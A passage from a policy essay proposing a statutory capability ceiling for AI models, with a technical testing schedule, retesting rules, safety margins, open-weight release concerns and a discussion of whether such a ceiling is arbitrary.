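> 2. A model is over the ceiling if it scores above 80% on the official test, under the conditions in the Schedule.
> 3. Those conditions must reflect what a small criminal group could achieve with the access the supplier offers.
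> 4. An official tester makes each finding and publishes the model version, the conditions and the date. A finding lasts six months unless a listed event reopens it.
> 5. The regulator may revise the Schedule, but not the ceiling, the group in subsection 3 or the penalties.
> 6. A supplier that relied on a finding commits no offence if it stops supplying the model within 30 days of losing that finding. This protection does not apply if the supplier concealed a better method or submitted a weaker version.

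The technical schedule would contain the details.

> (A) The test uses version 1.0 of the task set, which has 400 held-out tasks and a separate development set. Only the held-out score counts, averaged over three runs. (B) The tester tries every registered scaffold, reasoning effort and listed tool on the development set, then uses the best combination. Each task has a budget of $50 and enough machine resources that more would not change the score. (C) The tester fixes every spurious failure on the development set. The search ends when 20 further changes, of at least three kinds, bring no gain. (D) Testing reopens if there is a new public scaffold, a new tool or form of access, a large gain on a comparable model, a large fall in prices, or a leak of the tasks. (E) Anyone may challenge the result by submitting a scaffold, which the regulator screens within two weeks.

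Under subsection 1, the supplier needs a finding from a defined test and does not have to prove that no better scaffold exists. Until the next test, the public bears the risk that this one missed something. With 400 tasks, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a result of 79% or 81% would justify more runs before the tester makes a finding.

### What belongs in the statute

The legislature should decide whom the law protects against, how much capability is too much and what happens to violators. These are political choices, and developers need them to stay stable. Scaffold lists, prompts, budgets and task versions belong in the schedule, because testing practice changes faster than legislation can. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi similarly proposes writing tests at several computing budgets into technical annexes to the EU's Code of Practice.

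But a technical schedule can change the real limit without changing the number in the statute. The EU's road test multiplied the emissions limit by a "conformity factor" to allow for uncertainty in the test and the portable equipment. *The European Real-Driving Emissions Regulation*, a critical paper from the transport research group ICCT, records that the first-stage factor rose from 1.6 to 2.1 before the rules took effect. This let a diesel car emit 168 milligrams per kilometre under a nominal limit of 80. According to AECC's *Real Driving Emissions*, the Commission took an amendment to Parliament and the Council after the EU's General Court raised concerns. The factor later fell to 1.43 and, in September 2023, to 1.1, or 88 milligrams.

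A capability regulator could weaken an 80% ceiling in the same way by halving the budget or dropping a strong scaffold. A sensible safeguard is to run several models under the old and new schedules and publish the difference in scores. The regulator could then revise the test on its own authority to draw out more of a model's capability, but would need the legislature's approval for any revision that lowered scores by more than, say, 3 points.

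Task updates need the same check. Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because all the latest models solved them every time. That makes sense for a leaderboard, since such tasks no longer distinguish between models. In a legal test, dropping them would lower every strong model's score, so the regulator should either keep the easy tasks or openly reset the ceiling.

### When to test again

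UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends considering new tests after significant changes to a system or to the methods available outside the company. Changes to the system include adding web search, a longer context window or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. Changes in outside methods include new agent frameworks and new ways to bypass a model's safeguards. Falling token prices should count too, because they let a $50 budget buy more attempts and longer runs.

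The regulator can't retest every model each time somebody publishes a scaffold. It could first run the scaffold on one or two models, then retest any comparable model whose last score plus the observed gain would exceed the ceiling. If 72.44% were Sonnet 5.5's official score, an 8-point gain on a similar model would be enough to trigger a retest. Retesting a model that scored 40% could wait. Since models gain by different amounts, the regulator should also retest a few of the models that this rule skips.

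In UK AISI's testing tiers, a quick automated test takes one to two weeks, including the report, and the most thorough kind takes several weeks. If a regulator needed two weeks to screen a new scaffold and four to retest a model, and the supplier then had 30 days to withdraw the model, it would stay on sale for about ten weeks after the scaffold appeared.

A margin below the ceiling can cover that delay. The best listed score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose by about 11 points a month between March and July 2026, partly because of better models. At that rate, covering a ten-week delay would take a margin of about 26 points. An alert line at 54% could trigger a deeper search and continuous monitoring, whereas a ban at that score would stop many harmless models. For coding, switching between two good scaffolds often changes the score by no more than about 5 points, but Zhang and colleagues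 list several scaffold changes that added 7 to 16 points on coding and command-line tests. An alert line at 64% would cover gains of that size.

Companies already use such buffers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy under which the developer may test more often or adjust its alert threshold if progress outpaces the buffer. The review recommends more detail on how the developer makes sure the buffer is wide enough.

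A model cannot be recalled once its weights are public, but a regulator could still order commercial hosts to stop offering it and warn the people most at risk, such as the maintainers of software it can attack. Private copies would keep working, with whatever scaffold their owners added. The main decision therefore has to come before release, after tests that include fine-tuning, and has to require a wider margin below the ceiling than a hosted model needs. A developer could also offer the model through an API for several months first, while outsiders look for better scaffolds, and release the weights only if the model stays well below the ceiling.

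Stopping one company's model also delays the spread of a capability for only a limited time if others publish their models. On cyber tasks, UK AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If a closed model crosses a hacking ceiling, defenders may have about half a year to prepare before a similar open-weight model is released.

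### Is such a ceiling arbitrary?

A developer whose model is legal with one scaffold and illegal with another could reasonably call the ceiling arbitrary. The weights are the same in both tests, and the regulator could have chosen three runs or five, or a budget of $50 or $100. It seems unfair for a criminal penalty to depend on such choices.

One reply is that other laws also rest on specified procedures that somebody had to choose. Police enforce speed limits with approved devices, and a drug test depends on a particular sample, laboratory method and cut-off. People accept these procedures largely because they are known in advance, apply to everyone and measure something connected to the harm.

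The comparison with speed cameras is imperfect, because two working cameras give nearly the same reading, while Astra's best scores in the two scaffolds differ by 37 points. Vehicle emissions are a closer comparison. Emissions on the road were about nine times the laboratory limit, and the EU responded by keeping the limit and improving the test procedure. A large effect from test conditions is therefore a reason to choose them carefully, but it doesn't by itself make a limit meaningless.

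A bigger problem with the 80% example is that nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at that score. ARC Prize describes its games as closed-ended, with fixed mechanics and goals, and says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Even if the schedule specified the test conditions perfectly, the ceiling would be arbitrary, because puzzle games don't measure hacking or weapons design.

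The reply is weakest when the thing measured can improve after the test. No later invention can change whether a driver was under the speed limit at noon. A better laboratory method might find a drug that an earlier test missed, but the drug was already in the sample. A new scaffold, however, can add abilities to an approved model as well as reveal hidden ones. The earlier score is still correct for its date and conditions, but it no longer describes what people can do with the model.

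For hosted models, the law can deal with most of this by setting expiry dates, requiring retesting and protecting suppliers who relied on an earlier finding. Each finding then applies only to a model at a particular time and can be corrected later. UK AISI's early account supports limiting findings this way, because AISI considered the science too immature for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

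The comparison with speed limits fails for public weights. The regulator decides only once, and that decision has to cover scaffolds and training methods that don't exist yet, which no test score can account for. Lawmakers would have to justify a ban or a release on other grounds, such as how much harm the model could do if its abilities grew and how well defenders could cope.
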